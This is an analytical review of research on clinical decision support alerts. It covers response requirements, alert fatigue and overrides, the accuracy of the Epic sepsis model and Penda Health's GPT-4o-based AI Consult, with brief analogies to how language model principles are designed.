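*Requiring physicians to respond to computerized reminders improves their compliance* (Litzelman, Dittus, Miller and colleagues, 1993) reports a six-month trial at a general medicine practice in Indianapolis, with 176 doctors, most of them residents, and more than 5,000 patients. All the doctors received printed reminders for three cancer screening tests: a stool test for hidden blood, mammography and the Pap test for cervical cancer. One of the two groups also had to circle one of four responses: done or ordered today, not applicable to this patient, patient refused, or next visit.

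Doctors who had to respond to the reminders followed 46% of them, compared with 38% for doctors who didn't have to respond. Both groups received the reminders, so this eight-point gain is in addition to any effect of the reminders themselves. Litzelman and colleagues think that circling a response made doctors consider the standard of care and commit to an action unless there was a good reason not to. This fits McDonald's idea that doctors mostly overlook things they already mean to do.

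The effect varied by test. Adherence rose from 49% to 61% for the stool test and from 47% to 54% for mammography, but the rise from 18% to 21% for the Pap test was not statistically significant. A doctor can order the first two in a moment, but a Pap test takes several minutes and needs the patient's cooperation. *Improving preventive care by prompting physicians*, a meta-analysis published in 2000, found a similar contrast. Prompting doctors raised Pap testing by 5.8 percentage points and flu vaccination by 18.3, while how the prompt was delivered made no significant difference. The task may therefore matter more than the design of the message. Experience may matter too, since Litzelman's team found a significant effect among residents but not among senior doctors.

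The responses also showed why adherence stayed below half. Doctors marked 21% of the reminders as not applicable, usually because the computer record was incomplete, and when the researchers checked the completed forms, they found that the doctors were right 96% of the time. Doctors reported that patients refused in another 10% of cases, so they could have followed at most about 69% of the reminders. The response form also had a space for corrections to the record, which doctors used in 14% of cases, while doctors in the other group made corrections on fewer than 1% of their forms. Because of this extra space, the trial did not completely isolate the effect of requiring a response, but it came much closer than a comparison between different hospitals could.

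Developers of language models can run this kind of experiment more easily, as Yang and colleagues did with their four constitution conditions. The closest equivalent of Litzelman's trial would be to test the same principles with and without a requirement that the model state whether each one applies before it answers.

### What the direct comparisons support

*A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) collected 66 trials, most of them randomised, that compared two versions of a system, or a system with and without some addition. The evidence is thin because the trials are spread across 14 different comparisons and 43 of them had a high risk of bias. The researchers rated their certainty as low or moderate for every feature.

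Litzelman's result does not hold up well in this larger collection. One trial found that requiring a response changed adherence by 0.1 points. Three others, which the researchers could not adjust for baseline differences between groups, had a median change of −2.0 points (interquartile range −2.9 to 8.0). The upper figure matches Litzelman's gain, so Litzelman's trial is probably one of the three, and the other two seem to have found small losses. Requiring a response can evidently work, but a designer can't count on it. Roshanov and colleagues add that the requirement becomes dangerous when clinicians accept advice merely to avoid giving a reason.

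Automatic delivery had the largest effect, with a median gain of 22.2 points over advice that clinicians had to request. Only three trials tested it, and the certainty is low, but the effect makes sense because clinicians can't follow advice they never open. The result gives some experimental support to the feature at the top of Kawamoto's list. A language model that must decide for itself to look up its principles could likewise fail to read them.

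More patient-specific advice also helped. Using additional data about the patient produced a gain of 6.2 points in one trial and a median gain of 3.0 points in three others. Van de Velde and colleagues have moderate certainty in this result. This result contradicts the negative figure in Kwan's table, which comes from comparing 107 trials with 15 that lacked patient-specific information. The direct comparisons within trials are more believable, because those 15 trials may have differed from the others in many ways.

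Measures outside the message brought smaller gains. Combining a system with support such as training sessions or the backing of respected colleagues added 4.8 points, and sending the advice to another member of staff as well as the doctor added 4.1. Patient education and similar measures were the most frequently tested addition, with ten trials, and added 3.1 points.

Changing the content of the advice has mostly had little effect. Two trials compared systems that made recommendations with systems that didn't, and found differences of −0.4 and 1.0 points, so making recommendations, another of Kawamoto's four features, has little experimental support. In some direct comparisons within Kawamoto's review, stronger wording, more specific recommendations and references to the literature made little difference. Involving local clinicians in the system's development did not help much either. These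 results are a reason to test whether firmer wording or an added justification in a language model's principles changes its behaviour before relying on it.

Other popular advice rests on correlation or expert judgement. None of the 14 comparisons tested whether it helps to let clinicians act directly from the message, so the support for that feature comes from Kwan's table. The trials that compared advice before a visit with advice during it changed several things at once, so they can't show the effect of timing. The case for considering alert fatigue comes mainly from studies of how clinicians respond to alerts, since the trials provide almost no evidence that designing for it raises adherence.

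The GUIDES checklist is the most systematic collection of expert judgement. Its developers drew 816 passages from 71 papers and reduced them to 16 factors, which a panel of 49 experts from 18 countries then reviewed. The panel considered trustworthy, evidence-based content the most important factor. That is a sound priority even if it doesn't make clinicians more likely to follow the advice, because following bad advice would harm patients. The panel approved the checklist unanimously, but Van de Velde and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have evidence that using it makes a system more successful.

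## Why do clinicians ignore so many messages?

Doctors override most of the alerts they see about drug interactions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of these alerts and estimated an override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a meta-analysis of 16 studies, put the rate at 90%.

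The usual explanation is alert fatigue, the tendency to disregard messages because too many are irrelevant or repeated. It may well be right, but a high override rate is weak evidence for it. If nine in ten alerts don't fit the patient, a doctor who reads every alert carefully will still override nine in ten.

### What an override rate leaves out

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of overridden drug alerts. In many of them, pharmacists or doctors checked the overrides against patients' charts and published guidelines. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and the checkers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The appropriate share ranged from 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Checkers within the same study rarely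 disagreed, so the spread probably reflects differences in the hospitals' alerts or the studies' criteria. O'Sullivan's team found a similar spread, with the inappropriate share ranging from 3.2% to over 90%.

The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts help only a little in explaining why they do it. The most common in Poly's review were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before". A doctor who clicks "will monitor" may be planning a blood test or may just want to close the window, so O'Sullivan and colleagues think this answer reveals little about fatigue. Another listed reason is "will adjust dose as recommended", which means some overrides partly follow the advice.

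*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a message about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 88% of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. The click data don't show whether they did so, but wanting a second reading before changing a prescription is different from ignoring the message.

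*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* provides better evidence of judgement. The alerts concerned common anti-inflammatory painkillers and appeared for patients whose genes make them slower to break these drugs down. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for patients with a record of taking such a drug before, but only 4% (37 of 949) of the alerts for other patients. Doctors who dismissed alerts without thinking would not have produced that difference. The override counts don't show whether earlier use was a good enough reason to override.

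The rate also depends on what researchers count. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* reports on a redesigned message that appeared 4.92 times per patient, up from 1.12 before the redesign. Clicks on its link stayed at 0.67 per patient, so the click rate per message fell from about 60% to 14%. Logs can also understate how often clinicians override alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that many doctors changed an order after an alert and then prescribed the original again. The researchers reclassified these cases as overrides if the identical prescription returned within 48 hours.

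### Overload and desensitisation

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two ways messages could cause alert fatigue. Overload means that a clinician receives more information than they have time or attention to sort, so they miss relevant messages among irrelevant ones. Desensitisation means that a clinician has seen a message so often that they stop responding to it, even when they have time to read it. The remedy for overload is to send fewer uninformative messages, and the remedy for desensitisation is to retire old messages or change how they look.

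If clinicians ignore messages because of overload, those who get more messages per visit should accept a smaller share of them, especially if many are uninformative. If the cause is desensitisation, clinicians should accept a new message often at first and less often over time.

Ancker's team tested both predictions on records from a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the 112 primary care clinicians in the data received 1,266,325 reminders and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and almost 1,000 drug alerts a year. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts overall, and the median clinician accepted practically none.

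A reminder counted as accepted only if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the set of orders it offered. A clinician who read a vaccination reminder and then ordered the vaccine the usual way would count as overriding it. True adherence was therefore probably higher than 19.4%, though we can't tell from the data how much higher.

Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit (ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82), so a rate of 20% would become 14%. About a quarter of reminders and almost a third of drug alerts were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen them for the same patient that year. For each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats, the acceptance rate was 10% lower (ratio 0.90, 0.86 to 0.95). The number of patients or visits a clinician handled in a year made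 no detectable difference to acceptance.

These results are consistent with overload. Repeated messages served as a proxy for uninformative ones because nobody could check more than a million messages by hand. But the results don't show what clinicians were thinking. When clinicians had overridden the first drug alert for a patient, they overrode 99.9% of the repeats. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss correct alerts. Clinicians may also have settled the question the first time and had no reason to reopen it.

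Ancker's team tested for desensitisation by tracking how often clinicians accepted six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65. That fall may have happened because more patients say late in the season that they have already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for about six months and then slowly declined, and the other three showed no clear pattern.

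Six reminders are not many, and these clinicians were already seeing thousands of messages a year. If they had already grown tired of reminders in general, they might have responded to a new one at a low rate from the start, with no further decline. The test can therefore show whether clinicians tire of a particular message, but it is poorly suited to detecting fatigue with messages in general.

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, did find a decline. For 36 weeks, they followed 178 doctors who received alerts asking them to consider patients for a clinical trial. Doctors responded to about half of the alerts at first and about 35% at the end. The response rate fell by a reported 2.7% every two weeks before levelling off. Health Data Management's *Study* reports that the share of alerts leading to a referral fell much further,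 from about 33% to 9%, so doctors who responded were increasingly doing so without referring anyone.

It is hard to blame this decline on the number of trial alerts, because there were only 907, or about five per doctor over eight months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*. Doctors may have learned that their patients rarely suited the trial, or lost interest in recruiting for it. Embi and Leonard drew these doctors from a randomised trial, but they measured the decline by comparing earlier weeks with later ones, so randomisation doesn't rule out these explanations. A request to help with research also differs from advice about a patient's own care. The painkiller alert, which did concern the patient's care, was accepted between 60% and 66% of the time in every year from 2020 to 2024.

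Other messages may have contributed to the decline, since even a rare message can reach someone who has been dismissing others all day. In a more recent trial of fluid restriction in heart failure, *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care*, clinicians also saw about five recruitment alerts each, but on the days they received one, they saw a median of 28 unrelated alerts.

In *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (2022), Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues separated the effect of other messages in the same visit from the effect of messages seen over the previous 90 days. They studied one alert that appeared at a Los Angeles health system when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression. The alert did not interrupt the doctor's work, and any response counted as adherence, including a note that the patient was already receiving treatment. The data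 covered 418 doctors and 55,649 visits.

After adjustment for differences among doctors and among patients, adherence to the depression alert was 35.2% when it was the only reminder in the visit and 29.7% when there were at least three others. The number of reminders a doctor had seen recently made a larger difference. Adherence was 39.3% among doctors who had seen fewer than 125 reminders in the previous 90 days, 42.0% at 125 to 333, 31.5% at 334 to 720, and 19.8% above that. The number of competing reminders in the visit mattered only for doctors in the middle two groups. Murad and colleagues suggest that doctors with few recent reminders were coping well, while those with the most were already ignoring so many that another made no difference.

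The pattern held when the researchers compared each doctor only with their own behavior at other times, so stable differences between doctors, such as some disliking reminders, can't explain it. Something that changed over time still could. The average number of competing reminders doubled in June 2019, and adherence then fell gradually over many months while recent exposure rose. The researchers did not adjust for the calendar date, and a gradual loss of interest in the depression alert itself would produce much the same pattern. The decline did begin before a major software upgrade in November 2019 and the Covid-19 shutdown in March 2020, so neither event could have started it.

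Evidence from both New York and Los Angeles therefore supports the overload explanation, as does some randomised evidence from outside the clinic. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial of public health messages in which each extra message per week cut the odds of recalling a message's content by 41%, although remembering a message is not the same as acting on it. However, they also cite a well-known review that found no relation across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

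The case for desensitisation is weaker, but the question is still open. Ancker's null result concerns single new reminders, while Murad's result suggests that clinicians may tire of messages in general. Long-term evidence is also scarce. *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) found that almost half of the measurements in 67 papers came from a system's first six months. A language model whose weights stay fixed can't become desensitised to a principle from one conversation to the next, though principles within a single context could still weaken one another's effect.

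### What an extra reminder costs

Taken literally, Ancker's ratio of 0.70 means that each additional reminder per visit multiplies the acceptance rate by 0.70, so a hospital could add so many reminders that clinicians act on fewer in total. Suppose clinicians accept 40% of reminders when each visit brings only one, which is roughly what the New York figures imply. They would then accept 40 reminders in 100 visits. With two per visit, the rate falls to 28%, but there are 200 reminders, so clinicians accept 56. The total reaches 59 with three per visit, then drops to 55 with four and 48 with five.

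If each added reminder multiplies the acceptance rate by *r*, the total accepted with *n* reminders is *n* × *r*ⁿ⁻¹ times the total with one. The table gives this multiple for the estimated *r* of 0.70 and for both ends of its confidence interval.

| Reminders per visit | Acceptance rate of each (*r* = 0.70) | Total accepted (*r* = 0.70) | Total accepted (*r* = 0.60) | Total accepted (*r* = 0.82) |
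|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 1.47 | 1.08 | 2.02 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 1.37 | 0.86 | 2.21 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 1.20 | 0.65 | 2.26 |

All values are relative to a visit with one reminder. At 0.70, the fourth reminder adds 0.34 to the total but lowers each of the other three from 0.49 to 0.34, a combined loss of 0.44. A team that measured only whether clinicians accepted the new reminder would record a success and miss the drop in acceptance of the older ones.

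The tipping point is very uncertain, even on these assumptions. At 0.60, the total falls with the third reminder, while at 0.82 it doesn't fall until the sixth. The calculation also treats every reminder as equally valuable, but a fourth reminder that prevents a serious error could be worth a few missed requests to update the record.

A more basic problem is that the calculation treats an association across clinicians as causal, though confounding could explain at least part of it. Clinicians with more complicated patients probably receive more reminders and have better reasons to decline them, and the study's measure of patients' illnesses may not have fully captured that difference. Declining reminders could also increase the number a clinician receives, if each reminder keeps returning until somebody acts on it.

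One of the study's results shows how misleading such associations can be. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, with a ratio of 1.91 for each extra alert. Adding drug alerts is not a plausible way for hospitals to increase vaccinations, and Ancker and colleagues suspect that the result reflects an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many drugs they take. If a hidden difference can nearly double acceptance, another could account for a 30% reduction.

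The Los Angeles figures are a useful check because they concern messages within the same visit and changed little when each doctor was compared only with himself or herself. Adherence to the depression alert fell from 35.2% with no competing reminders to 30.8% with one, but only to 30.6% with two and 29.7% with three or more. If doctors followed every reminder at these rates, they would follow about 35 per 100 visits with one reminder per visit, 62 with two, 92 with three and 119 with four. On these numbers, a fourth reminder is well worth adding. However, Murad and colleagues found that adherence differed much more with doctors' recent exposure to reminders, and each new reminder also adds to that exposure.

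So a hospital shouldn't adopt three reminders per visit as a limit. But the calculation gives it a reason to measure how clinicians respond to existing messages whenever it adds a new one, and to consider removing irrelevant messages first.

### Measuring fatigue itself

Researchers have argued about what causes alert fatigue without agreeing on how to tell whether clinicians have it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews that reported figures on alerts. Only one stated a criterion for deciding whether clinicians have alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts, which is a suspected cause of the fatigue rather than a direct measure of it. Twelve of the 22 reviews reported the number of alerts and ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

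Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall from an established baseline in the rate of appropriate responses, after accounting for other influences. A response is appropriate if the clinician accepts an alert that fits the patient or overrides one that doesn't. Suppose reviewers judge 80% of responses appropriate during a system's first months, and the figure later falls to 60% and stays there. If the mix of patients and the workload haven't changed, that would count as fatigue. A rising override rate alone wouldn't show fatigue, because the alerts might have become less accurate.

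This is better than counting overrides, but Ray's team describe it as hypothetical and nobody has validated it. It needs a baseline from before fatigue sets in, which may not exist for clinicians who already see thousands of messages a year. It could also miss overload during a single busy visit, which need not cause a decline over months. If 90% of alerts don't fit the patient, a doctor who dismisses every alert unread will be counted as responding appropriately 90% of the time. To detect this, reviewers would have to report results separately for the alerts that did fit.

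Ray and colleagues also explain how to look for fatigue by comparing types of alert. If tired doctors dismiss 80% of alerts without reading them, the override rate will be about 80% for every type, and the type that is most often right will have the most inappropriate overrides. If override rates differ between types, doctors are at least distinguishing between them. A high rate of inappropriate overrides for one type would then suggest that doctors underestimate the danger it warns about or that the alert explains it badly.

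Their example is a study of outpatient care in the Boston area. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat*, it covered more than 157,000 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 52%, and 53% of the overrides were appropriate. Poly and colleagues give the results by type:

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred alternative on the approved drug list | 85.0% | 57% |
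| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Class–class interaction | 69.7% | 69% |
| Drug–drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |
| Drug–class interaction | 24.4% | 88% |

These clinicians did not dismiss all alerts alike, since override rates ranged from 24.4% to 85.0% across alert types. They overrode drug-interaction alerts less often than several other types, but when they did, they were usually wrong. Ray and colleagues infer that the clinicians may have misjudged these alerts specifically. If so, making the severity of an interaction clearer would probably help more than showing fewer alerts, which could also hide real dangers. If override rates had been high for every type, more selective alerts would have been the better remedy.

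Other studies in Poly's review show that override rates by alert type are hard to interpret without knowing how many overrides were appropriate. In one intensive care study, clinicians overrode about 80% of allergy alerts, 82% of dose alerts and 87% of drug-interaction alerts. Reviewers judged more than 80% of the allergy and dose overrides appropriate, but none of the drug-interaction overrides. Such similar override rates, despite the difference in appropriateness, are close to what fatigue should produce. At an academic medical centre, clinicians overrode between 92% and 96% of alerts of every type, but 84.5% of their overrides were appropriate, so the similar rates there mostly reflect alerts that were not worth following.

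Different rates don't rule out fatigue either. The Boston clinicians overrode kidney alerts and allergy alerts almost equally often, but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with 12% of the kidney overrides. They may have read some types of alert carefully while dismissing others by habit.

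## How much does it matter that a message fits the case?

When clinicians override an alert, they are often right to, because it doesn't fit the patient. Selecting messages better helps. This is a retrieval problem, like a search engine's, in which the system must find the stored rules that apply to this patient at this moment. But even a good system produces mostly false alarms when the condition is rare, and clinicians don't always follow the messages that do fit.

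### The right rule, patient and moment

A statin reminder can go wrong in several ways. It can appear for a patient who stopped taking statins because of muscle pain, which is a false positive. It can fail to appear for a patient whose only high LDL result is in another hospital's records. If the latest result is three years old, the reminder may describe a problem that no longer exists. It can also be correct but badly timed, such as when the patient has come in with a broken wrist.

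Missing data are a common reason that messages don't fit the case, as in Litzelman's trial. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* explains an additional problem with drug alerts. Hospitals usually buy their lists of interactions from vendors, who can't see the patient's clinical details and so rate each pair of drugs for a generic situation.

*Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that more than half of the older patients with at least two drugs on their list had a combination that triggered an alert. Only one alert in eleven justified action before the next regular visit. Some of the rest were irrelevant, but others concerned risks that doctors were already managing, for example with blood tests. Those alerts were accurate but gave the doctor no useful information, so a system's measured precision depends on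 whether researchers count every accurate alert as correct or only the ones that were needed.

### Why alerts about rare conditions are mostly wrong

Two figures describe how well a trigger works. Sensitivity, or recall in search engineering, is the share of patients with the condition for whom the alert appears. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it doesn't appear. Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, depends on both figures and on how common the condition is.

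Suppose 2% of patients have a condition, and an alert has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Of 1,000 patients, 20 have the condition, and the alert appears for 16 of them. It also appears for 10% of the other 980, which is 98 people. That makes 114 alerts, of which 16, or 14%, are right. In general, if *p* is the share of patients with the condition:

positive predictive value = (*p* × sensitivity) ÷ [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

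| Patients with the condition | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 90% | 14% |
| 2% | 100% | 90% | 17% |
| 2% | 80% | 95% | 25% |
| 2% | 80% | 99% | 62% |
| 10% | 80% | 90% | 47% |

Catching every case barely improves the result, because nearly all the alerts come from the much larger group without the condition. Raising specificity helps far more, as does limiting the alert to a group of patients in which the condition is more common (last row). The same arithmetic applies when a program searches a large store of principles for the few relevant to a question put to a language model.

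### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

In sepsis, the body's extreme response to an infection damages its organs. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops. Epic Systems, whose record software is in more than half of American hospitals and health systems, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

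The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a 2021 study in which Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues independently tested a sepsis prediction model. They examined 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, 2,552 of which (7%) involved sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed the other 67%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so clinicians would have had to evaluate eight of them to find one case.

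Even that overstates how much clinicians would have learned from the alerts. Only 183 of the cases the model caught involved patients who had not received antibiotics promptly. Unless the alerts had prompted treatment in the other cases, the model identified one case without prompt antibiotics for every 38 stays it flagged.

Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 76% to 83%, while Singh's team found 63%. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without, so a coin toss would achieve 50%. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh objects that this trains a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. His team used a different definition of sepsis and discarded scores produced after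 a clinician had acted.

According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic replied that the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false positives. That is true, but a higher threshold could only have increased the share of cases missed, which was already 67%. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis.

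At a precision of 12%, there are about seven false alarms for each correct alert, so the alerts are worthwhile only if a correct one does at least seven times as much good as a false one does harm. If only the neglected cases count, the ratio is 37 to one. A quick check that sometimes saves a life could still be worth prompting, but the harm from a false alarm includes any attention it takes from other messages.

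*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the Epic sepsis model whose AUCs ranged from 47%, slightly worse than chance, to 83%. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

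Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Each hospital can train it on its own past patients, and it uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

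| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Specificity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 82% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 85% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 90% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 92% | 96% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. At the same sensitivity, only 7% to 14% of the old version's alerts were correct. The share of correct alerts also depends on how common sepsis is. The new version distinguished septic patients from others most accurately at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct there than in Oregon, where sepsis was more common. If MetroHealth had kept its own specificity but had Oregon's rate of sepsis, about half of its alerts would have been correct.

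The model's scores also meant different things at different hospitals. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

Missing data also reduced the share of sepsis cases the model could catch. The model can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, which had the highest share, catching 60% of the remaining cases meant catching about 42% of all cases.

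If staff responded each time a score crossed the threshold, they would have to deal with 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next four hours, compared with four to eight to find one who developed it at any point during the stay. Hiding repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but it wouldn't make the remaining ones more accurate. Wong and colleagues suggest that a nurse or a short team meeting could sort real cases from false alarms. Their study did not test whether the new version saves lives.

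### Making drug alerts more relevant

Hospitals have tried to make drug alerts more useful by ranking them, removing some or adding patient data. Ranking, or tiering, makes alerts for dangerous interactions look different from alerts for minor ones, or makes them harder to dismiss. The best-known evidence comes from *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009), which compared hospitals with and without tiers. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts where the system used tiers and 34% where it didn't, according to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*.

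That difference is very large, but the analysis was retrospective and hospitals weren't randomly assigned to tiers. A system that simply blocked the order would also record a rate of exactly 100%. If that happened here, the result would show the effect of removing clinicians' choice rather than getting their attention.

Later reviews disagree about tiering. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, a 2019 review, covered 39 studies of alternatives to the standard pop-up. Tiering, shortcuts for common corrections and a required reason for overriding did not appear to raise acceptance. Only tailoring alerts to clinical roles appeared to, for example by sending some to pharmacists instead of the prescribing doctor. However, the studies measured acceptance so differently that the reviewers considered their rates not comparable.

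*Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles, lists three studies in which clinicians accepted more alerts when the system used severity levels. One study was retrospective, and the other two compared acceptance before and after the change. In one of those two, the share of alerts that prescribers accepted quadrupled, but the hospital had also changed how alerts looked, how it tailored them and how often it checked each drug, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the severity levels.

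Removing low-value alerts seems a more direct way to improve relevance. Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center tried this in 2014 by switching off every drug interaction alert of intermediate severity and keeping the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of drug orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Among orders with a single alert, clinicians accepted 3.9% of interaction alerts after the change, up from 2.1%.

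This near doubling could have happened without clinicians becoming more attentive, because removing alerts that are accepted less often raises the overall acceptance rate. The number of interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461, and the number accepted fell from 398 to 175. If clinicians had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts, the 14,756 alerts removed would account for the 223 fewer acceptances, a rate of 1.5%. The researchers acknowledge that they might have found no improvement if they had been able to compare severe alerts alone.

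The hospital had also hoped that clinicians would pay more attention to other types of alert. But acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. This is evidence against a simple version of the overload theory, in which clinicians read more carefully as soon as they see fewer alerts. Perhaps the reduction in alerts was too small to matter, since one order in six still triggered one. Earlier studies of removing alerts had mixed results, and two of them found no change in the share accepted. Still, removing thousands of useless interruptions saved the staff some time.

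Adding a patient's laboratory results to an alert is one way to fit it to the individual. Some drug combinations can raise potassium to dangerous levels, so a recent potassium result helps show whether this patient is at risk. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* includes one randomised trial of this idea, with 2,140 alerts in primary care. Acceptance fell when the system added potassium levels to the alert.

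That may be a good outcome. Better information can properly lead to more overrides, because a doctor who sees a normal potassium level has a reason to go ahead with the prescription. The trial tested showing the potassium level to doctors. Using it to decide whether the alert should appear at all is a different intervention, which would have spared them some interruptions.

The potassium trial is the only randomised study among these tests of tiering, removal and laboratory data. Van de Velde's direct comparisons, most of them randomised, provide better evidence that fit matters, although Kwan's comparison across trials found no benefit from patient-specific content. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a US government review, found moderately strong evidence linking improved or targeted systems to fewer medication errors and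 injuries from drugs. Few studies measure such injuries, and only five of the 44 that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes.

### Advice on request

Another way to avoid irrelevant messages is to wait until the clinician asks. An infobutton is a small link beside an item in the patient's record, such as a drug or a diagnosis. When the clinician clicks it, the software uses that item and details such as the patient's age and sex to find and open relevant reference text. Infobuttons don't interrupt clinicians, because they choose when to click. But people who don't know they are making a mistake rarely look it up.

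The main difficulty with advice on request is getting clinicians to use it. In Van de Velde's direct comparisons, it did much worse than automatic advice. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, had a similar experience with a language model. In February 2024 it introduced AI Consult, a tool with a button that clinicians could press for feedback on a patient's notes or treatment. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports that they used it in about 60% of visits.

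The feedback itself seemed good. Penda's reviewers audited 100 cases, rated 85 of the model's responses 4 or 5 out of 5, and rated none unsafe. But in many cases, clinicians did not act on correct and practical feedback, so Penda rebuilt the tool to give feedback without a request.

### A language model that checks every visit

Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide most of Penda's care. Penda already had a system of fixed rules. Adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year of its introduction, though Penda was also making other efforts to improve quality. But the rules covered only some common conditions. A language model can read free-text notes and comment on problems that no rule covers.

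The new version of AI Consult splits the retrieval problem between ordinary software and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The software handles the timing by sending the notes to the model whenever a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications. The model then assesses whether anything needs attention, using a prompt that contains local information, a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of each level of severity. A green rating means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge but can still reject the advice in it.

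Penda needed many attempts to get the timing and thresholds right. At first it planned to check the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to reverse. Early versions also showed too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable by textbook standards but unrealistic in a busy clinic, so staff rewrote the prompt and its examples to correct them. When the tool went live, heavy traffic delayed its responses until engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

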